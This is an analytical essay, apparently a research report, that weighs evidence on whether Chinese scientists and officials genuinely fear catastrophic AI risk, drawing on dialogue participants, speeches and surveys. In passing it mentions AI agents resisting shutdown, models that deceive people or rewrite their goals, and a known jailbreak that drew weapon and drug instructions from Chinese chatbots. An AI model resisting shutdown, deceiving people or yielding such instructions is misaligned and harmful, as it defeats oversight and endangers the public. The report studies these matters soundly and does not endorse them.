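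### Four optimistic texts, item by item

To find out how far the published case relies on dialogue participants, one can list the evidence in optimistic texts and ask where each item came from. Four texts are useful for this because their authors are careful and worked in different ways:

- Sheehan's 2024 article describes how Chinese views changed between 2020 and 2024.
- AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in 2025, condenses the study of CnAISDA by Singer and his colleagues.
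- Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared Chinese and American documents in their original languages.
- Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America and Johns Hopkins University, wrote for the Financial Times in November 2026. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried her article in Arabic.

In the table below, each event, document or body of work that an author offers as a sign of Chinese concern counts once. The table leaves out items that the authors present as censorship or political control. The column for Siddiqui and colleagues differs from the others because it counts the Chinese documents in their dataset rather than steps in an argument.

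| Origin of the evidence | Sheehan | AI Frontiers | Siddiqui and colleagues | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue participants | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Research papers and laboratory reports | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Official documents and acts, including court rulings | 5 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Company pledges, actions and documents | 1 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Private conversations and rumours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
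| **All** | 17 | 10 | 30 | 9 |

Another reader might split or merge some of these items, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the shares range widely, from about two fifths of Sheehan's evidence to none in the last two columns.

Sheehan relies on dialogue participants most. His seven items are a forum with Western scientists in Beijing in June 2023; public warnings by Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and others; a paper Yao and Xue Lan wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; the first two IDAIS statements; Yao and Zhang's role in the British-commissioned report on AI safety; and speeches by Yao and Zhou Bowen at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. They include his most alarming material. The paper with Bengio and Hinton warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets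 on safety.

His explanation of events also depends on these items. As he tells it, elite scientists became worried first, Chinese academics have more say in policy than American ones, and the leadership then began to issue clearer statements about safety. If the scientists are left out, the official statements remain, but the article no longer explains why they appeared.

The AI Frontiers article contains three items from participants, all about CnAISDA: its eminent leaders, its founding document and the panels it hosted in Shanghai in 2025. The article gives them little weight. It describes the panels as "only words" and says the association has done little of substance about risks on a global scale. It also notes that none of the Chinese firms that signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

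The better evidence for the optimistic case comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a procedure for managing frontier risks and test results for Chinese and foreign models. Earlier tests in China had rarely covered strategic deception, or AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratory also used the British AI safety institute's testing software. Test results are stronger evidence than signatures because producing them takes work and other researchers can repeat the tests. However, Concordia AI was the laboratory's partner on both publications, so this evidence also comes partly from the circle around the dialogues.

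Siddiqui and colleagues largely address the objection that Chinese talk of AI risk is a performance for foreigners. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Of their 44 documents, 30 are Chinese: 13 from companies, 11 from state bodies, three from the Party and three from others. Researchers tagged each document line by line for type of risk and method of governance, then graded the agreement between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They did not calculate how often coders agreed, though two authors judged each case of overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

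The study's two sources for government documents were Concordia's 2023 report on AI safety in China and a database called Digital Policy Alert. Concordia would naturally have looked for documents about safety, so the dataset can't show what share of Chinese AI policy is concerned with it. The lead author also works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS. None of this makes the coding wrong, and the results do little to support the forum's cause. Agreement was strong on only two risks, poor reliability and a lack of openness towards users, which are faults that ordinary consumer products can have.

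Sacks is the furthest from the dialogues. She argued against commentators who believe that American researchers protect humanity while China protects only the Communist Party, but she conceded part of their case. Her first piece of evidence is a September 2026 essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a threat to political and ideological security. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) presents the same essay alongside the view that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more than it fears rogue machines.

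Her evidence for wider concern comes mostly from courts and regulators. Chinese judges have ruled for people who lost their jobs to AI, and the Supreme People's Court held in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury or damage. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan drew the leadership's attention to Baidu's driverless cars. Only one item comes from private conversations. During a summer visit, many technology firms told her they were worried about complying with new rules on chatbot companions. She also reports that some had withdrawn such products from app stores, which readers could check, unlike what the firms told her.

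### What remains without the participants

Without the statements by dialogue participants, Sheehan still has ten items, AI Frontiers has seven, and Siddiqui and Sacks keep everything they had. Most of the evidence therefore remains, but much of it isn't about catastrophe. Only two of Sacks's nine items are: a frontier AI risk report connected to the internet regulator, and a new safety framework from China's main standards body. The others are about jobs, liability, suicide and driverless taxis. They show that China does regulate AI, contrary to a fairly common belief in Washington, but a government that is strict about chatbots may still not worry much about superintelligence.

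Gao Wen is the strongest example among scientists once the IDAIS signatories are set aside, since he signed none of the statements from 2023 to 2025. Sheehan recounts that in a 2021 paper, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, Gao and his co-authors concluded that if an AGI keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human abilities, then without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". But at the Shanghai conference in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou wanted research urgently rebalanced towards safety. One case is weak evidence, but selection would also produce more urgency inside the IDAIS circle than outside it.

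Sheehan's argument about the Third Plenum also doesn't depend on anyone who attends dialogues. At that meeting, in July 2024, the Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The word they used, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security", so Sheehan looked at where the sentence appeared. It was in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while a separate part of the document covered AI-generated content. He inferred that the leaders had large physical dangers in mind, not political posts. Later commentary was less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but no frontier risks, whereas an article in the *People's Daily* discussed the controllability of large general-purpose models. Sheehan called the picture mixed. His inference seems sound, though limited.

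Siddiqui and colleagues found little about loss of control in the domestic Chinese documents they collected in April 2024. They found "some evidence" of concern about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, but far more discussion of it in American documents. The Chinese documents also contained little about other dangerous capabilities. One draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A think tank under the industry ministry tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

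The two September 2026 documents that Sacks cites go much further. By her account, the risk report includes a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and the framework responds to incidents in which AI agents resisted being shut down. Comparing her hand-picked examples with the 2024 dataset, which was not hand-picked, exaggerates the change. Even so, official institutions in 2026 were writing about loss of control in terms that Siddiqui's team would have struggled to find two years earlier, and an outsider can see this without asking Yao or Xue.

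Government behaviour supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. But neither side agreed to slow down, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry had dismissed American proposals to do so as "fearmongering".

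There is also some popular interest. AI Frontiers' study of how Chinese media covered four Western essays on advanced AI estimates that coverage of two of the essays reached more than a million readers each. State-affiliated outlets took little part. One discussed two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The readers were not dialogue participants, but reading about a danger does not show that they believe in it.

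A reader who distrusts every dialogue participant can still conclude that China regulates AI seriously, that Party leaders count it among threats to public safety, and that Chinese institutions have studied how people might lose control of it. But that reader loses most of the evidence that eminent Chinese scientists consider the risk urgent, and nearly all of the evidence that their concern influenced the leadership. None of the four texts claims that China would accept a slowdown. Sheehan considered binding agreements a long shot, and the AI Frontiers article ranks frontier safety below economic growth among Beijing's priorities.

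Campaigners tend to be less careful. MIRI's memo presents CnAISDA as a promising sign and names Xue, Zeng and Yao among its leaders. Without those three people, the association would lose its authority and the memo would lose its personal warnings. The memo also dates the association's founding to June 2025, four months after its launch in Paris.

A dialogue participant can still be a good guide to other people's evidence. In the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier. A sceptic may suspect that Tse, as the founder of Concordia AI, chose a convenient speech. That is a reason to read Ding's other speeches alongside this one rather than ignore it.

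The sceptics' evidence should be sorted in the same way. Colville's second article for the China Media Project uses no testimony from Chinese dialogue participants either, although it cites Bengio on the dangers of releasing frontier models openly. Colville relies mainly on official plans, an accident involving a driverless car and his organisation's own tests. In those tests, a well-known trick that OpenAI had long since blocked got chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. The tests are good evidence that these companies' safeguards were weak in late 2025, but poor evidence about what officials or scientists fear, because companies can be careless even when their government is worried.

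The sceptics' choice of subject isn't neutral either. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, treats "international signaling on AI safety" as one of five strands in how China carries out its AI strategy. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence operations, paid for the work. The agency has more reason to ask how China uses talk of safety abroad than whether anyone in Beijing believes it.

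### Documents with familiar authors

The participants also influenced some of the documents that remain once their own statements are excluded. The clearest case is the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which Sheehan describes as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered policy. Xue Lan's committee produced the norms, and two years later he signed the paper with Bengio and Hinton. An analyst who cites the norms as official confirmation of Xue's warnings is therefore relying partly on Xue himself.

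Other documents show the same overlap. According to the China Media Project, two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the March 2025 standard. Companies renewed their safety pledge in Shanghai that July under the auspices of CnAISDA, which Yao, Xue and Fu Ying help to lead. Sacks does not name the drafters of the 2026 risk report, so dialogue participants may have contributed to that too.

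Official texts can also be aimed at foreign readers even when they appear in Chinese. An expert commentary published with the 2025 version of the government's AI safety framework said the framework would help to "gain international trust" (China Media Project's translation) and prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. A year later Xie Hui (2026), a researcher at a Beijing foreign policy institute, used the framework this way in an article attacking Western talk of a Chinese AI threat. Writing on the state-run website China.com.cn, he listed the framework's three editions, of September 2024, 2025 and 2026, as proof that China had never avoided the risks of AI. The latest edition is probably the framework that Sacks cites. A document can promote China's image and still describe a real worry, but its existence alone doesn't show which purpose came first.

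The Western authors are not fully independent either. Sheehan and Singer are colleagues at Carnegie, and Siddiqui and colleagues thank all three CnAISDA study authors for comments on their drafts. This is normal in a small field and probably improved the work. But three of the four texts come from people who read each other's work, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among three strangers.

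The overlap does, however, suggest that these scientists have influence. In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which Sheehan notes echoes the norms that Xue's committee had written. The Carnegie Endowment study of CnAISDA likewise treats the association as an example of ideas about AI safety spreading from abroad into a different political system. The similarity doesn't prove that Xi's drafters used the committee's text, and Party leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, mostly with national security in mind. But if the phrase did come from Xue's committee, Xi's use of it is rather good evidence that somebody in Beijing was listening to Xue, though it does little to corroborate what Xue believes.

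## Do these scientists say the same things to Chinese audiences?

If Chinese scientists feign concern about AI risk to please foreigners, they should express less of it when they speak or write in Chinese for people in China. A scientist who wants to please Yoshua Bengio gains little by warning a hall of Chinese engineers about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Anyone who reads Chinese can compare what these scientists say to each audience, without private contacts in Beijing. The comparison is imperfect, because foreigners also read Chinese sources and Chinese audiences exert pressures of their own.

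At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said he suspected that China had no conversation about AI risks parallel to America's. His main worry was that America would make things too complicated for itself and move too slowly. Logogram quotes him in its review of what three Chinese scientists have said about AI risk, and calls his assumption about China silly.

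### Three scientists in Chinese

Logogram chose Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they are among the most vocal Chinese scientists on safety but have had less Western press coverage than some others. They also represent different parts of Chinese AI. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institutes central to AI research in their cities. Huang is also a professor at Peking University, and Zhang is a professor at Tsinghua.

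Huang has the longest record of thinking about advanced AI. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one, and he listed self-improvement among the reasons machines might pull ahead. He was hopeful that the superbrain might be less narrow-minded than humanity and help people escape their physical limits, though he admitted it was too early to say whether angels or devils would turn up. He sounds more worried in his later comments. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, and puts the flood of low-quality AI text in the second group. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do anything people can, and asked what would be left for people to do.

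Zhou says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he took up safety in public only recently. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, his debut as the laboratory's director, he complained that only 1 per cent of investment went to AI security or to work that put safety first, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). He also proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, so that neither gets ahead of the other.

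Zhang, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has worried mostly about AI that works badly. In a speech at the internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of very rudimentary ones. At the time, he considered deepfake fraud a serious danger and dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. But he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Logogram thinks he means something like long-term goals and the ability to plan strategically.

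### How much weight their words can bear

Logogram shares many of these worries but finds some of the reasoning weak. A 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote suggests giving AGI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score best. But the next paragraph says that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and would require simulating a whole brain. The paper also uses "consciousness" to mean the ability to learn efficiently in one place and a machine's evasion of human control in another.

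Zhou's main theoretical proposal, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", sorts safety techniques into three levels. The first makes a model's behaviour roughly acceptable, the second lets people intervene in the model, and the third has the model reflect on its own values. Logogram objects that the ladder puts similar training methods on different levels, and that some entries, such as "scalable oversight", are techniques researchers hope to develop but that don't work yet. SafeWork-R1, the model that Zhou's laboratory built to be safe by design, doesn't obviously differ in its training from other leading models. Zhang wants AI to be controllable but also thinks intelligent machines need some freedom from human control, and Logogram does not report how he would reconcile the two.

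These weaknesses are hard to interpret. A government campaign would probably have produced tidier arguments, so the muddle suggests that the scientists were working through the ideas themselves. But someone who talks about AI safety for prestige might not work out the details either. Some of the ideas come from abroad. Zhou introduced his 45-degree line soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph. The term "treacherous turn" in the 2021 paper, meaning the point at which a capable AI stops obeying, comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The scientists could have learned much of what they say in Chinese from Western authors and still believe it.

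Logogram doubts that these scientists are putting on a show for foreigners, mainly because of the audiences they address. Many of the speeches were not promoted in English, so they would have been a very poor way to deceive foreigners. Whatever the motive, the speeches have mainly affected Chinese opinion, because these scientists are among the most authoritative voices on AI that an interested Chinese layperson is likely to hear. The timing of Huang's superbrain article also supports Logogram's view. He published it eight years before the first IDAIS meeting, when Chinese views on the subject had hardly any foreign audience.

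Political limits apply within China too. Logogram suggests that experts sometimes repeat a message because they are told to, but can speak more freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. AI Frontiers describes a small act of self-censorship by a Chinese headhunting firm, which replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" when it translated a Western essay on AI risk. Logogram records Zhang's concern about biased algorithms and fraud, but nothing from any of the three about the state misusing AI.

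Voicing concern about AI can also bring prestige and money inside China. Zhang is chief scientist of the security firm RealAI, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The work of a scientist's institute is some evidence of whether he means what he says. Huang has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou came to the subject later, but his warnings are more convincing than that would suggest, because his laboratory does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities and has published a procedure for managing frontier risks.

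None of this makes the three typical. All are senior, Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, and Zhang spent two years at the University of Illinois. They are also not far outside the circle that foreigners already know. Huang signed the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and Zhou took part in the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. More importantly, Logogram picked them because they talk about safety. That is a sensible way to find out what worried scientists say, but it can't show how many scientists are worried. Searching Chinese texts for a phrase such as 生存风险 (existential risk) has the same flaw.

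A reader of the review commented that the well of Chinese thinking seemed "narrow and shallow". The reader checked the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's map of the world's research papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese institutions had more than a tenth of the papers. The relevant clusters covered topics such as explainability and attacks on models, with little about superintelligence. The 2021 Chinese paper similarly complained that Chinese academics and companies cared more about developing AI than about the security of AGI.

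### Gao Wen before different audiences

Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, is the last of the seven names on that 2021 paper, so its warning of an "inevitably" catastrophic result if AGI improves itself without safeguards is Huang's as well as Gao's. Sheehan cites the warning as evidence about Gao and Logogram cites it as evidence about Huang, but the two citations count as one piece of evidence.

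Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper in Chinese for a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on secure and self-reliant AI. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines whose "autonomous consciousness" escapes control. Their readers were Chinese engineers and policy advisers. English readers can study the full text partly because Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, both later of Concordia AI, helped translate it. Gao is listed last, a place senior scientists often take without drafting much of the text, but Sheehan reports that he later lectured on the subject.

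Gao sounded calmer at the World AI Conference in July 2024, where he described AGI as a distant possibility. Concordia AI lists him, with Bengio, among the speakers at its forum there. His two positions are compatible, since the paper described what would happen if AGI improved itself without predicting when that would happen.

On 2 December 2026 Gao went further at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just published essays in favour of pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. "Development is paramount," Gao replied, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala,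 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said no single worry should be enough to justify restrictions that hinder AI.

Gao put his name to his most alarming statement in a Chinese journal and sounded least alarmed at events with foreign speakers or hosts. If he were performing for foreigners, we would expect the opposite. English-language coverage presented the Hong Kong forum as a rebuff to Silicon Valley, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described a friendly academic meeting. It quoted university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary on cooperation and trust and mentioned neither Gao nor the argument about slowing down.

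But the forum took place five years after the paper, and the political setting had changed as much as the audience. In 2021 recursive self-improvement was a speculative topic on which China's leaders had no evident position. By December 2026 the Foreign Ministry had called American proposals for a slowdown fearmongering, and Gao sat on a national advisory committee on AI. He may well believe that development comes first, but it would have been awkward for him to say otherwise.

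His reservation is probably more revealing, because the ministry's rebuff didn't require it. Gao said that regulators should restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That is close to the advice of the 2021 paper, which recommended that AGI serve people passively instead of learning on its own initiative. The paper also called for a "controlled intelligence explosion" and more trained specialists, but not for a pause. Gao's tone seems to have changed more than his view of which machines are dangerous and what to do about them.

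The Hong Kong remarks need the same care as the IDAIS statements. Kanchwala's headline labels three scholars "Chinese leaders", although one of them, Xue Lan, chaired the session and expressed a worry of his own. Kanchwala and Faisal both rely on the same newspaper report, so they count as one source for what the panel said.

### Andrew Yao and Xue Lan at home

Sheehan writes that Yao has raised AI safety in talks since about 2020, and more often and more urgently since 2023. On 4 July 2024 he gave the keynote at a Tsinghua forum in Shanghai, where he called for urgent work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and on ways to test it. He also wanted China to use its own strengths to build a governance framework suited to the country, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG, the institute that organised the event. Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global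 AI governance* adds that he thought rules for very large models were urgently needed.

A year later he was blunter. MIRI notes that in June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and drew attention to existential risks. In July he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, had no theoretical guarantees (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). According to GMT8 Press (2025), he added that AGI might become smarter than people and hard to control, a fear he attributed to "AI experts".

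This is milder than the paper he wrote with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which mentioned human extinction, but the danger is recognisably the same. In China he presents it more as a problem for a new science, and as something his country can be good at. That might be tact, or it might equally be the natural style of a theorist who became known for proving things about algorithms.

Evidence about Xue is weaker. At the Shanghai forum he said that AI was developing far faster than regulation and that no single regulator could manage it. On Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026 he complained that existing international agreements were too fragmented to work as well as they should. His message hardly changed between the two audiences, but both remarks were about institutions, and neither mentioned mass death. MIRI says in its memo that Xue has expressed concern about the "deadly potential"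 of superhuman AI. That is fair if it refers to the paper with Bengio and Hinton, which he also signed, but the words MIRI quotes from him are about treaties. The evidence supports the conclusion that Xue sincerely wants more coordination, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

This is also an easier test than the one Logogram set, because Yao and Xue were speaking in China but could expect outsiders to hear them. The 2024 forum included a video speech by a United Nations official, the World AI Conference attracts foreigners, and Shine and Yicai's international service publish in English.

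### Fearing AI and opposing a slowdown

Someone who opposes a slowdown may still be worried about AI, though Western readers often treat that opposition as proof that they aren't. To favour a slowdown, a person must believe that the danger is serious, that delay would reduce it, and that rivals would wait too. Gao could accept the first and reject either of the others. As jacquesthibs points out, the November 2026 article in *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival without calling for a slowdown.

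Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, but in a mid-2025 interview he argued against holding AI back. He said people should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but build stronger shields. Logogram observes that a six-month pause does interrupt AI development, even though it may not make existing AI less capable. Huang also claimed in the interview that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime.

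Zhou's 45-degree line implies that if safety falls behind, developers can return to the line by speeding up safety work or by slowing down everything else, though Logogram does not report him saying so. His complaint about the 1 per cent suggests he thinks safety is far behind, so his law would require a slowdown unless money and talent move into safety quickly.

In Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, disagreed with Amodei and Altman for a different reason from Gao's. He described AI as an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and he wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and he called for mandatory incident reporting. He may have conceded more than he intended with this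 comparison, because aviation authorities don't let a new airliner carry passengers until it is certified.

The panel agreed that the industry already faces recursive self-improvement, which makes Gao's position harder to defend. He would restrict only systems that can outgrow their design or change their goals, which requires recognising them in time. Xue warned the same audience that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule aimed only at dangerous systems could apply too late. Regulators would then have to hold back a wider range of models until testing improved, much like Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Neither account of the forum records Gao's answer to this, or whether Xue would accept such a limit.

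## What do surveys of Chinese researchers and the public find?

Surveys choose respondents by a sampling rule, so an organiser's contacts should matter less than they do in the dialogues. The ideal survey for comparison with the dialogue participants would ask a random sample of AI researchers in China, anonymously and in Chinese, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. None of the surveys below did all of this. The international surveys of researchers sampled systematically but reported no separate results for China. The surveys within China asked more direct questions, but their organisers found respondents through social media or at two elite universities.

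### International surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They ran the survey in October 2023 and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, 15 per cent of those they reached. One group of 1,321 gave a median probability of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

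Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median 10 per cent chance of extinction, against 5 per cent for those from North America and Europe, and expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner. This doesn't fit the idea that fear of AI is a Western fashion. But when asked about the long-run effect of such machines, Asian graduates gave "extremely bad" outcomes the same 5 per cent as everyone else, and gave "extremely good" outcomes a higher probability. The paper has no figure for China alone, and its "Asia" group includes graduates from India, Japan and South Korea, as well as Chinese graduates who have since moved to California.

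*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 randomly selected researchers with papers in an online repository. Only 7.6 per cent started the questionnaire, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 300 of them from people working in China. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. The paper does not break these answers down by country. If respondents in China answered like the rest, only about ten of them named existential risk, which is too few to compare with respondents elsewhere.

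The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud. Both questions also have faults, because people asked for a probability will give one even if they have never thought about the matter, and people asked for their greatest worry can't mention their second. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the Grace survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

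Both surveys also share some of the dialogues' selection bias. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, to people who had published in English, and 77 per cent of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84 per cent as likely. A 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), covered authors from just two conferences, and academics were again more likely to answer. These surveys, like IDAIS, therefore miss engineers at Chinese companies who publish nothing in English.

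The surveys avoid other parts of this selection, however. Respondents didn't need permission to travel or a friend among the organisers, and the London team wrote to junior as well as senior co-authors. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract mainly people interested in extinction. Only 10 per cent of their respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. Their survey is therefore a better guide than any joint statement to what internationally published researchers think, though not to how the Chinese researchers among them differ from the rest.

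Panels of risk specialists are much less useful for this purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were in North America or Europe and 17 were in Asia. Even if all 17 were Chinese, they would be people who had already chosen to work on AI risk.

Interviews provide some indirect evidence about everyone else. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a professor from China who had written about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo and found that "people don't think it's possible". The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented". Other interviewees who knew Chinese AI research also reported widespread scepticism. This is hearsay from a few people,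 but it suggests that Chinese scientists who take runaway self-improvement seriously are in a minority. The Hong Kong panellists, who did take it seriously, may have done so before their colleagues did, or opinion may have shifted during the year.

### Surveys within China

Zeng Yi, one of the six most frequent IDAIS signatories, was behind two of the few surveys that have put such questions to people in China. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) asked about "strong AI", by which they meant both AGI and superintelligence. They collected the answers in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so the results are dated. The second survey, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter within a week. A year later, in *Survey*, Corvino and Li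 (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, in Chinese.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 | 1,032 | Does strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% yes |
| Zeng and Sun | May–July 2021 | 1,032 | Should strong AI be developed? | 77% yes |
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | To 4 April 2023 | 566 | Do you support a pause of at least six months? | 33% yes, 31% no, 30% thought it would not work |
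| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 | Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no, 21% neutral or unsure |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17% worried, 64% not, 19% neutral or unsure |

Zeng and Sun published their questionnaire openly and shared it through WeChat, so nobody can calculate a response rate. About 300 respondents were AI scholars or developers, and they were less convinced of an existential risk than respondents outside the field. The sample also included 63 distinguished scientists recruited through four Chinese academic bodies. Of these, 72 per cent saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample.

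Zeng led this survey and Huang Tiejun helped to reach the academic bodies, so it is not an independent check on how representative their views are. Because the questionnaire spread from an AI ethicist's contacts, it probably reached people who care more than average about AI ethics.

The figures of 68 per cent in 2021 and 17 per cent in 2024 come from different respondents answering different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that Chinese fear of AI collapsed in three years. Respondents in 2021 said whether strong AI would pose a risk, assuming it existed, so they could answer yes even if they didn't expect it before 2120. The 2024 respondents were students who said how worried they were, and only half of them thought AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Writers could cite figures from this table to support either the claim that China is alarmed or the claim that it is relaxed.

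The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Corvino and Li point out that American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a US research group, asked them a nearly identical question. When the students considered only the risks of AI, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The students differed more clearly from Americans over a pause in AI development, which 35 per cent of them favoured, compared with 58 to 61 per cent of Americans in earlier YouGov polls.

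In both Chinese surveys, about a third of respondents supported a pause. In the 2023 survey, opposition was stronger among people who worked on large models, at 46 per cent, though the published percentages suggest that this group numbered only about 70. Of the same people, 81 per cent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services. That is much easier to support, because the question did not specify what the framework would forbid or who would bear the cost. Some respondents opposed a pause because they thought the models were overrated, which implies a lack of concern, but others thought a real halt was impossible and may still have been concerned.

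More recent evidence comes from people closer to power. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly 12 influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven kinds of risk over the coming decade. The respondents included people who inform government regulation and company policy. In early 2024, they ranked the effect on jobs sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, jobs had risen to second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific and acknowledges its selection bias.

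This small group is still informative because its bias would probably push the result the other way. Chinese policy experts who talk to an American researcher about AI risks are more likely than most to have encountered Western arguments about catastrophe. If even they worry more about unemployment, the signatories' priorities are unlikely to be typical of Chinese policy circles. However, a ranking shows only which risks worry people more, and a participant who puts catastrophe third may still think it quite likely.

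### Optimism about AI in general

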